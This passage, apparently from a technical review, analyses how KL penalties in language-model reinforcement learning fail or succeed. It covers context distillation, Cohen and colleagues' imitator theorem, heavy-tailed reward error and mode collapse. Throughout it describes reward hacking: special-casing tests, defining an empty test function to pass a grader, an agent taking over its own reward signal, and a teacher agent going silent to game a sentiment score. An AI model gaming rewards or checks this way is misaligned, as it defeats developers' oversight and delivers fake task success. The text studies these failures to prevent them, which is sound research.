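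Inoculation prompting depends on the same gap, but the bad behaviour remains in the model to some extent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, models that had learned to write insecure code under an inoculation prompt could still be misaligned more broadly when the system prompt was "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, appending a set of instructions to every test prompt raised misalignment in all the models it measured, but only slightly in those trained with inoculation prompts. A deployed model will meet many changes of context besides the removal of g.

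Some methods also mix contexts within a single update. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) and *P^2O* (2026) sample responses with a hint in context but compute the update as if the hint were absent, so that the model learns to work without it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the hint in context for both sampling and the update, arguing that the mismatch makes training much less stable when rewards are sparse. *P^2O* handles the mismatch by filtering out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two contexts. To know what the penalty constrains in such runs, a developer has to check which context the code uses for each probability.

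Reference-only guidance constrains π(· | x), the distribution users get when the model's context contains no instruction. If training reaches the optimum at β = 0.1, the coding agent special-cases 0.15% of the time without the instruction. The objective does not constrain π(· | x, g), so it does not determine how the model behaves if someone puts the instruction back in its context.

### Distillation with no task reward

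If the task reward is zero, or the same for every response, reference-only guidance leaves only the KL term to optimize. The optimum is then the prompted distribution, and β doesn't affect it because β only scales the loss. In the coding example, the target is a policy that special-cases 0.001% of the time without being told not to. This is on-policy context distillation, in which the model samples responses without the guidance text and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a model that has the text.

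Ye and colleagues tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The guidance text was a set of notes the model had written about earlier games, chosen for how much they helped on validation games. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 9.4% of test puzzles without the notes and 48.4% with them. After 50 training steps against a frozen copy that had the notes, it solved 53.9% without them.

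When the copy shared the policy's weights and changed with it, the result was only 18.8%. The researchers attribute this to the instability of a constantly changing target. Another weakness of this form of the objective is that the loss is zero for any model that responds identically with and without the text, including one that has learned to ignore it.

A policy that reached the optimum exactly would match the prompted model, so it is odd that the trained model did better. Ye and colleagues point out that the trained model was trained on data that the prompted model had never used. For the games and mathematics, they also kept the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained model's measured performance.

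Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, built on the same code but averaged the last three checkpoints. They distilled optimised system prompts for answering medical questions and classifying harmful content into four models. In all eight combinations of model and task, the trained model's accuracy without the prompt was within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's accuracy with it. This is roughly what the theory predicts, although even equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the distributions are equal.

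The main experiment restored the guidance text after training. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 73.2% of the medical questions correctly with the system prompt. After training, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it, and restoring the prompt overturned 15.7% of the answers it had gotten right without it. In eight of fourteen configurations, which also covered games and mathematics, restoring the text the model had learned from reduced its accuracy and overturned many correct answers. The highest rate of overturned answers was 41.2%, on a grid-navigation game called Frozen Lake. Each game result came from a single random playthrough, so chance explains some of the reversals in the games, but the question-answering tests used deterministic decoding.

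Adding a penalty for disagreement between the model's outputs with and without the text reduced the overturned share in twelve of the fourteen configurations, by 7.2 points on average across all of them. In one case where the text was still useful, the penalty lowered the win rate with the text from 86.5% to 70.1%. All of these results come from one training seed.

The unconstrained distribution matters more when training repeats. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran distillation in rounds. In each round, the latest model played new games, wrote new notes and served as the next frozen reference. Success rates on Frozen Lake and Sokoban rose from round to round. But when *ReSAIL* ran the same method for three cycles on simulated household tasks and a crafting game, success rates were lower after the third cycle than after the first in all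 six settings. The largest drop was from 66.7% to 41.4%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar household tasks.

In tests that held the tasks and notes fixed, the model's success with notes also fell over successive cycles, which would weaken each new target. Adding only the shared-guidance penalty raised a 4-billion-parameter model's third-cycle success on the unfamiliar tasks from 38.5% to 53.9%. This suggests that the declining ability to use notes was part of the problem, though other training changes also helped.

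### Which text makes a good target

A text that shifts the model further isn't necessarily better to learn from. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and varied only the text in the frozen copy's context. This text was either a full worked solution, averaging 657 tokens, or a much shorter hint, such as a named strategy, a general framing of the problem or just its category. The full solution moved the copy's predictions furthest from the untrained model's in every case. It gave the best results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the best short hint beat it by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and by 1.6 at 8 billion. These figures use each benchmark's best checkpoint. The framing and category hints kept an average advantage at the two larger sizes over three seeds.

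General instructions may also carry over better to new tasks. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate statements into formal logic for an automatic solver. The models copied a larger model that was given either the correct translation of each problem or the same few sentences of formatting instructions for every problem. The instructions did better in seven of eight tests on a dataset not used in training, by 4 to 17 points. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying the untrained model's mistakes, so they compared correct answers with well-targeted advice. They also used the forward KL divergence, which has the same exact optimum as the reverse KL when there is one text and no task reward.

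With several texts, the direction of the divergence does matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flux-OPD* that training a single policy against a mixture of prompted references with reverse KL leads to their normalised geometric mean, whereas forward KL leads to their ordinary average. Suppose that half of the coding agent's training uses the instruction against special-casing and half uses text that leaves the rate at 5%. The rate of special-casing is then 2.5% under the ordinary average but only about 0.07% under the geometric mean. With reverse KL, one text that strongly discourages a behaviour can nearly remove it from the target, even if the other texts leave its rate unchanged.

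A good target can still be out of reach in practice. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts but did much better on with guidance text. On-policy distillation improved the model only marginally on these problems, while training on responses written by the prompted model improved it substantially, including on a separate set of 100 problems that it had also always failed.

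In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. When they trained it on the prompted model's responses, it learned answers of every length quickly. With on-policy distillation, the shortest answers improved first and the longest last. They conclude that the model can learn the later part of an answer only once the earlier part has begun to appear in its own samples.

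## Why a small KL divergence may not keep bad behaviour out

When a developer trains a policy on a reward that is only roughly right, harmful behaviour may not stay rare, even if the policy stays within a small KL divergence of a reference policy that almost never does anything harmful. Two theoretical results from 2024 describe ways this can happen. One concerns a reference that only imitates the policy the developer trusts, and the other concerns a reward that is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount.

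### The case for the penalty as a safety limit

The argument depends on how much the KL divergence must grow for a rare behaviour to become more common. If the reference policy does something once in a million times, a policy within 0.08 nats of it must do it less than 1% of the time. If the reference never does it, neither does any policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference.

Other measures of closeness protect less well. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets a policy give 1% probability to outcomes the reference never produces. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. They consider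 the KL divergence safer, but object to the reference that developers measure it from.

The penalty can also work in practice. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could pass by defining its own empty test function. The untrained model never did this. After training without a penalty, it did so in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt used at evaluation. After training with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, it never did, but its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

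The researchers also tried applying a penalty of the same weight only under the model's default prompt, while applying the reward under a different prompt. With this setup, cheating stayed at 0.2% or less. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 40.7% under the ordinary penalty and 38.0% before training. Accuracy varied by several points between repeated runs, so the cheating result is much more reliable than the accuracy result.

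It is not obvious why a weight of 0.05 was enough. With a reward range of 1, the earlier bound on log-odds is very loose at this weight, so the exact optimum may well have included a lot of cheating. Perhaps the penalty kept cheating too rare for training to find and reinforce. Zhao and colleagues explain the success of their version this way.

They could also count how often the model cheated, which a developer often can't do. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, points out that the right strength for the KL penalty is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the hacking.

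### A reference that imitates the trusted policy

Developers rarely have the trusted policy itself. They have a model that has learned to predict what trusted people do, where "trusted" means only that these people would avoid the particular outcomes the developers fear. Developers hope that keeping the policy they train close to this model will also keep it close to the people, but Cohen and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed.

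In a version of their example, an operator never presses a certain button and an imitator presses it 1% of the time. KL(operator ‖ imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes presses a button that the operator never does. Even if the agent pressed the button every time, its divergence from the imitator would be only 4.6 nats.

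The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. Training a model to predict people makes the forward divergence, KL(people ‖ model), small, and the penalty then limits KL(agent ‖ model). Neither quantity limits KL(agent ‖ people).

The main theorem is about an ideal imitator, to test whether better imitation would solve the problem. This imitator is a weighted mixture of all computer programs that could be generating the data, a method called Solomonoff induction. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as data arrive. The imitator first observes the actions of trusted people. An agent then takes over, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life.

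Suppose an event E now occurs that has never occurred before. The theorem states that some policy earns almost the maximum reward from then on, while its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and one bit is 0.69 nats. U is the function the agent maximises, v is the reward the policy has to beat, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for planning. The term with ξ is the hardest to interpret, but v can be any number below the maximum, so one can choose a v that makes its product with ξ simple, perhaps by giving up some reward.

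The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a variant that makes the same predictions until E occurs, then starts searching for high-reward actions. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Data from before E cannot reduce this share, because both programs have made the same predictions. When E occurs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the prediction that people will now start maximising U. Until E occurs, an agent can copy the imitator with zero divergence. If it then starts maximising U, it is never more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce any given sequence of actions, so the divergence is at most Δ bits however long the agent continues.

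The proof doesn't depend on how the trusted people would really behave after E. They might never do such a thing, but the imitator has no data on them in that situation, so it can't rule it out.

The size of Δ still matters. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary program text. A planner and a reward function would normally take far more than that, unless the programming language had them built in. So the theorem does not show that 20 nats is an unsafe budget for any particular agent. The theorem matters because Δ does not grow with the agent's lifetime, whereas a limit set per token or per action allows a larger total the longer the agent runs. The danger also depends on the agent being able to find the high-reward policy, and on near-maximal reward being harmful. The researchers' example is an agent that takes control of its own reward signal.

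More training data helps very slowly. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and more data only uses up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is a new event, which is simple to describe whenever T is. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions.

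No real agent will run for that many steps, so in practice the argument depends on more ordinary surprises. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real model by training an agent with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had learned only to predict text, as the reference. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, which was higher for more positive replies. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

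The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good weight. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a weight large enough to stop this prevented the agent from learning at all. So they built a policy network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent earned much less reward.

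The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student usually then said nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agents with a 20-nat KL budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit in even more. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral also gave a higher probability to more of them. The 10-nat budget was too small to ensure silence every time, but the agents used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

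GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model's teaching better than that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents in 82.3%.

With a KL divergence of ten nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts, but they did not measure this.

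Cohen and colleagues then continued training with 512-token conversations and the same total KL budget, which halved the divergence permitted per token. Silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A policy can therefore have a low divergence per token and still behave wrongly through almost the whole conversation, and they advise developers to track the total divergence.

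The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an exact Bayesian imitator. The experiment does show that reward can steer a real model into a simple pattern that was probably rare in its training data, with a modest KL divergence.

A LessWrong commenter, responding to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggests applying the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the text as well as to its tokens. A summary of the silent lesson might be improbable even if each empty line is likely. The commenter adds that someone would need to test whether strange behaviour produces improbable summaries.

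### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator instead. Suppose three explanations of how the trusted person behaves are still plausible, and they give a dangerous shortcut probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the three, whereas a pessimistic one uses the lowest, which here is zero. Because it does this for every action, its probabilities usually add up to less than one. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

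If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the person. The ordinary imitator lacks this guarantee. The set of plausible explanations can be made wide enough to include the true one with high probability, but with a wider set the imitator asks for help more often. Earlier work on this imitator proved that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

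Nobody yet knows how to build it for a large language model. Several separately trained models might substitute for the set of explanations, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit how far the agent surpasses people.

The same concern seems to apply to instructed references, which Cohen and colleagues do not discuss. An instructed model only approximates someone who follows the instruction, and the approximation is likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations. For example, the coding agent's reference, with "Do not special-case the tests" in its context, might special-case 0.001% of the time on familiar tasks but 1% of the time with a testing tool it has rarely seen. Making the shortcut certain would then take 11.5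 nats of KL divergence on familiar tasks but only 4.6 with the unfamiliar tool. A developer who measured only familiar tasks would overestimate how well a small KL divergence prevents special-casing.

Adding "If you are unsure, ask" to the instruction might make a safe action more likely. It would not give the pessimistic imitator's guarantee, which comes from taking the lowest of several probabilities, because a prompt doesn't make a model do that.

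### When reward errors have heavy tails

Even a perfect reference policy may not protect against a bad enough reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Their paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

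Their result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(sx) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law, such as P(U > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1, is heavy-tailed.

The construction takes all responses with a measured reward above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. It keeps their relative proportions the same, and does likewise for all the other responses. The expected reward rises by roughly c or more, since a share c/t of responses now earns at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

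(c/t) · ln[1 / P(U > t)],

where P is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. For the power law above, the figures are as follows.

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | Probability after the change | Gain in expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
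| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |

The reward gain in the last row is a hundred times that in the first, with less than a quarter of the divergence. With a light tail such as P(U > x) = e^(−x), raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1% raises the average reward by only about 10 and requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats.

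The true value, V, hardly changes, because the policy still behaves like the reference almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average cannot change much when the divergence is small. In the limit, the measured reward grows without bound while the true value is no better than the reference's.

The earlier limit of R/β on the rise in log-odds requires a bounded reward, so it gives no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed. In that case, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses is infinite at every β, and the tilted distribution does not exist. A pass-or-fail reward can't have this problem. Strictly speaking, neither can a reward model with a limited context, because it can score only finitely many texts. The theory is still a useful approximation if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

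### What reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

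Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the catastrophic case, though a stronger search might find sequences with much higher scores.

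Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either, because the theorem that a weaker penalty leads to ever higher true value also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but is large only for middling responses, so nearly all the responses with the highest measured rewards are middling. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

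In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and modelled optimisation as selection for ever higher measured reward, without a KL penalty. When true value and error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the true value, even though the true value's correlation with the measured reward fades to zero. When the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is low, selection drives the true value to its minimum.

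Training may not find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one of many families of policies that score well, and think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They consider failure more likely if the trainer holds the divergence at a fixed level. A policy could then make more extreme errors at the same divergence by hacking less often or by letting the quality of its other responses decline. Once rewards are very large, that decline reduces measured reward by less.

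In a LessWrong discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader asked why errors should have heavier tails than true value. Someone replied with cases of reward hacking that reach very high scores, but added that errors might stay small if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept receiving new data.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a more hopeful result. No matter how little information a proxy reward carries about the true reward, there is at least one proxy that improves on the starting performance if a KL term limits optimisation strongly enough. But the result doesn't guarantee that a developer's own proxy will do this.

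### Penalising large ratios more heavily

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios can dominate it. For the first row of the table it is 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15, and for the second it is 18.4, compared with 0.0003. The paper proves that capping the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in measured reward when the reward's tail falls like exp(−x^θ), for any θ above zero. The power law in the table has a heavier tail, so this result doesn't cover it.

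The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against a small reward model and used a stronger one only for evaluation. Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, but the evaluation score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the evaluation score generally rose and then levelled off.

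The same contrast appeared when a model was trained to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense as text. Here the heavy tail came from the exploitation itself, so a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may not stay that way under training. However, all these runs used a penalty weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. So the Rényi runs also had a stricter penalty, which could explain part of the improvement.

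None of these studies instructs the reference to avoid reward errors, but the construction suggests that such an instruction would help very little against heavy tails. Suppose an instruction makes every response above the threshold 5,000 times less likely under the reference. In the table's first row, the divergence would rise from 0.15 to 0.24 nats for essentially the same gain in reward. In the second row, it would rise by less than 0.0001 nats. The tail would stay heavy because the instruction reduces the probability of all these responses by the same factor. To make the tail light, the instruction would have to suppress responses more strongly as their measured reward increased, and there is no particular reason to expect a general rule against cheating to do that.

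## Whether reverse KL narrows behaviour

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, and many researchers blame the reverse KL penalty because reverse KL is "mode-seeking". People use that term for two claims. The textbook claim is that when a distribution is too simple to match its target, minimising the reverse KL divergence fits it to one of the target's peaks. This is correct, but it matters only for policies that can't match their targets. The other claim is that a reverse KL penalty makes the target itself, the best possible policy, concentrate on one kind of answer. Whether the target is narrow depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference's probabilities.

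### Fitting one curve to two peaks

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. We have to approximate it with a single normal distribution.

| Fitted distribution | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.72 |

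Minimising the reverse divergence fits the curve to either one of the target's two peaks and ignores the other. Minimising the forward divergence gives a wide curve that covers both peaks and is highest at zero, between them, where the target has almost no probability.

The choice of divergence doesn't matter if the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match the target. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so fully minimising either one gives the same result. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every option reproduces both peaks of its target under either divergence.

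A language model is far more flexible than a normal curve, but it uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may not be able to match its target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that such a policy can still collapse onto part of the target, as in the textbook example. One target it considers is the reference restricted to correct answers. The reverse divergence from this target is infinite for any policy that ever answers wrongly, while the forward divergence is normally finite. But minimising the forward divergence requires samples from the target, which are scarce on problems the reference rarely solves.

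The KL penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference, but the textbook claim, applied to training, concerns the policy's divergence from the target, which is the tilted distribution. As the earlier derivation showed, training with a reverse KL penalty also minimises a reverse divergence from this target. Switching to a forward KL penalty changes the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the resulting gradient is not that of a forward divergence from any fixed target.

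### What shapes the target

For any two responses, the tilted distribution gives

log[π*(y₁ | x)/π*(y₂ | x)] = log[π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to work out when the optimal policy is narrow. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the ratio depends only on the reward gap and β. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. When rewards are finely graded and the penalty is weak, the optimal policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on one response.

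If two answers earn equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. In one simulation, the reference made one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, and the trained policy ended with the same 15-to-1 ratio. The policy had started uniform over 100 tokens, so this ratio came from the KL penalty.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. Another simulation had two peaks, one with a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other with a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. They should be equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The formula gives the following ratios between the two peaks' probabilities.

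| β | Probability of the better-rewarded peak, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

The simulated policy did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1. The earlier coding example, where special-casing reached even odds near β = 0.043, uses the same calculation with different numbers.

Whether an unchanged 15-to-1 preference counts as collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, the optimal policy uses A about 94% of the time and B about 6%. B becomes about three times as common, and the chance that it appears at least once in eight samples rises from 15% to 40%. GX-Chen and colleagues would still call this policy collapsed,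 because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, but a developer who only wants B to remain available might be satisfied.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that entropy, a common measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, can fall simply because wrong answers disappear, while the correct ones remain as varied as before. The paper proposes a penalty only on changes within the set of correct answers. In its experiments, this penalty limited accuracy less than the ordinary one did and preserved the variety of correct answers. It still had side effects, because responses share the model's weights and changing the probability of one affects others.

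### The target under a forward penalty

With a forward KL penalty, and as long as the reference can produce the best-rewarded responses, the optimum is

π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y)),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep the reference's proportions, so changing the direction of the penalty does nothing for the rarer one.

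Unequal rewards also lead to concentration under a forward KL penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that all strategies except the best-rewarded one have a total probability of at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best-rewarded strategy's probability under the reference and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. As β shrinks, this limit falls in proportion to β, while the corresponding probability under a reverse penalty falls exponentially in 1/β. For example, if two answers are equally likely under the reference and earn 1.0 and 0.9, the lower-reward answer has a probability of at most 5β under the forward penalty and exactly 1/(1 + e^(0.1/β)) under the reverse penalty.

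| β | Share of the worse answer, reverse penalty | Share of the worse answer, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.5% |

When rewards differ slightly, the direction of the penalty matters a good deal at the same small β. A developer could also get the 4.8% with a reverse penalty by setting β to about 0.033. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the penalty's strength matters more than its direction, although the developer has to choose β much more carefully with a reverse penalty.

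### Equal rewards and guidance text

With a prompted reference, equally rewarded behaviours keep the relative probabilities they have under the guidance text, whatever the value of β. In the version of the coding example where honest repairs pass every test, honest repair therefore remains about 50,000 times as likely as special-casing.

This protection requires the rewards to be equal. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of just 0.011 cancels a lead of 50,000 to 1. Suppose the developer adds a small bonus for short code, and special-cased code earns 0.02 more from it than an honest repair does. Special-casing would then be nearly 10,000 times as likely as honest repair. At β = 0.1, the same bonus would only reduce honest repair's lead to about 41,000 to 1.

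The prompt also limits how much variety the penalty can preserve. If the prompt specifies one method of repair and the reference policy uses that method almost every time, the optimal policy will rarely use any other, even if several would pass.

### A reward that favours rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to design a target that gives all good answers equal probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), finds the response z in each batch that has the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every response y that reaches the threshold then receives

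r(x, z) + β[log π_ref(z | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

instead of its own reward. The second term is a bonus for rarity that exactly cancels the reference's preference. It can be small. For an answer 15 times as rare as z, it is 0.027 at β = 0.01.

In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of penalty weights collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. MARA improved the trade-off between correctness and variety under both reverse and forward KL penalties.

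In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on open-ended conversations with one reward model and scored on new prompts with a different one. The algorithm that MARA modifies scored 1.28 and produced an average of 3.9 distinct kinds of answer among ten samples. MARA scored 1.45 and produced 4.1 kinds with a reverse KL penalty, and scored 1.60 and produced 4.6 kinds with a forward KL penalty. Each average is uncertain by about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a reasonably clear gain in variety. A separate measure, based on how much the answers differed in meaning, did not improve with either version.

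The 1-or-2 experiment supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation. The exact optimum would have kept the untrained model's proportions of 1s and 2s, but nearly every run dropped one of the numbers. Most kept 1, which the untrained model preferred, but some kept 2. The shape of the target can't explain the runs that kept 2, so the training process must also have narrowed the policy.

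### Five ways to write a query

The most direct evidence against the reverse KL penalty comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They built a model that answered questions in five styles of SQL, a language for querying databases, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Afterwards they sampled 32 answers to each question and identified each one's style from its opening. The model had used all five styles before training. After training with a reverse KL penalty, it gave most of its answers in a single style, whereas a forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

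The ratio formula doesn't predict this collapse. If the reward depends only on whether a query is correct, all correct queries keep their relative probabilities from the reference. A style's share at the optimum is then roughly proportional to its share under the reference times its success rate. Five equally common styles with success rates between 50% and 60% would remain almost equally common.

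The prediction changes if training can make a whole style more or less likely but can't pick out the correct queries within it. Each style then behaves like a single answer whose reward is its success rate. Suppose one style succeeds 10 percentage points more often than each of the other four. With a reverse penalty at β = 0.01, the policy would favour that style over each of the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. A forward penalty of the same weight would leave about 8% for the other four together, which is two or three answers in 32. The textbook claim would then apply to a language model, because the policy would be too inflexible to match its target. This explanation would reconcile the result with GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, but the experiment did not test it.

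Where the samples come from may matter as much. In their main method, Li and colleagues sample the untrained model before training and store correct answers to the problems it nearly always solves. On those problems, the loss is only a forward KL term, estimated from the stored answers. On all other problems, the model learns from the reward with no penalty. Minimising forward KL on the stored answers amounts to ordinary training on them, and the researchers compare it to rehearsal. The stored answers still include styles that the policy no longer produces. Trainers normally estimate a reverse penalty from the policy's own rollouts, which contain no examples of a style once it has disappeared.

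They used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on BIRD, a set of SQL problems. They tested the trained model on BIRD, on a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The figures below are pass@16 for SQL and an average of pass@k for mathematics, with k between 8 and 64.

| Test | Before training | No KL penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
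| BIRD | 75.0% | 67.7% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Spider | 93.2% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics | 60.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% | 61.0% |

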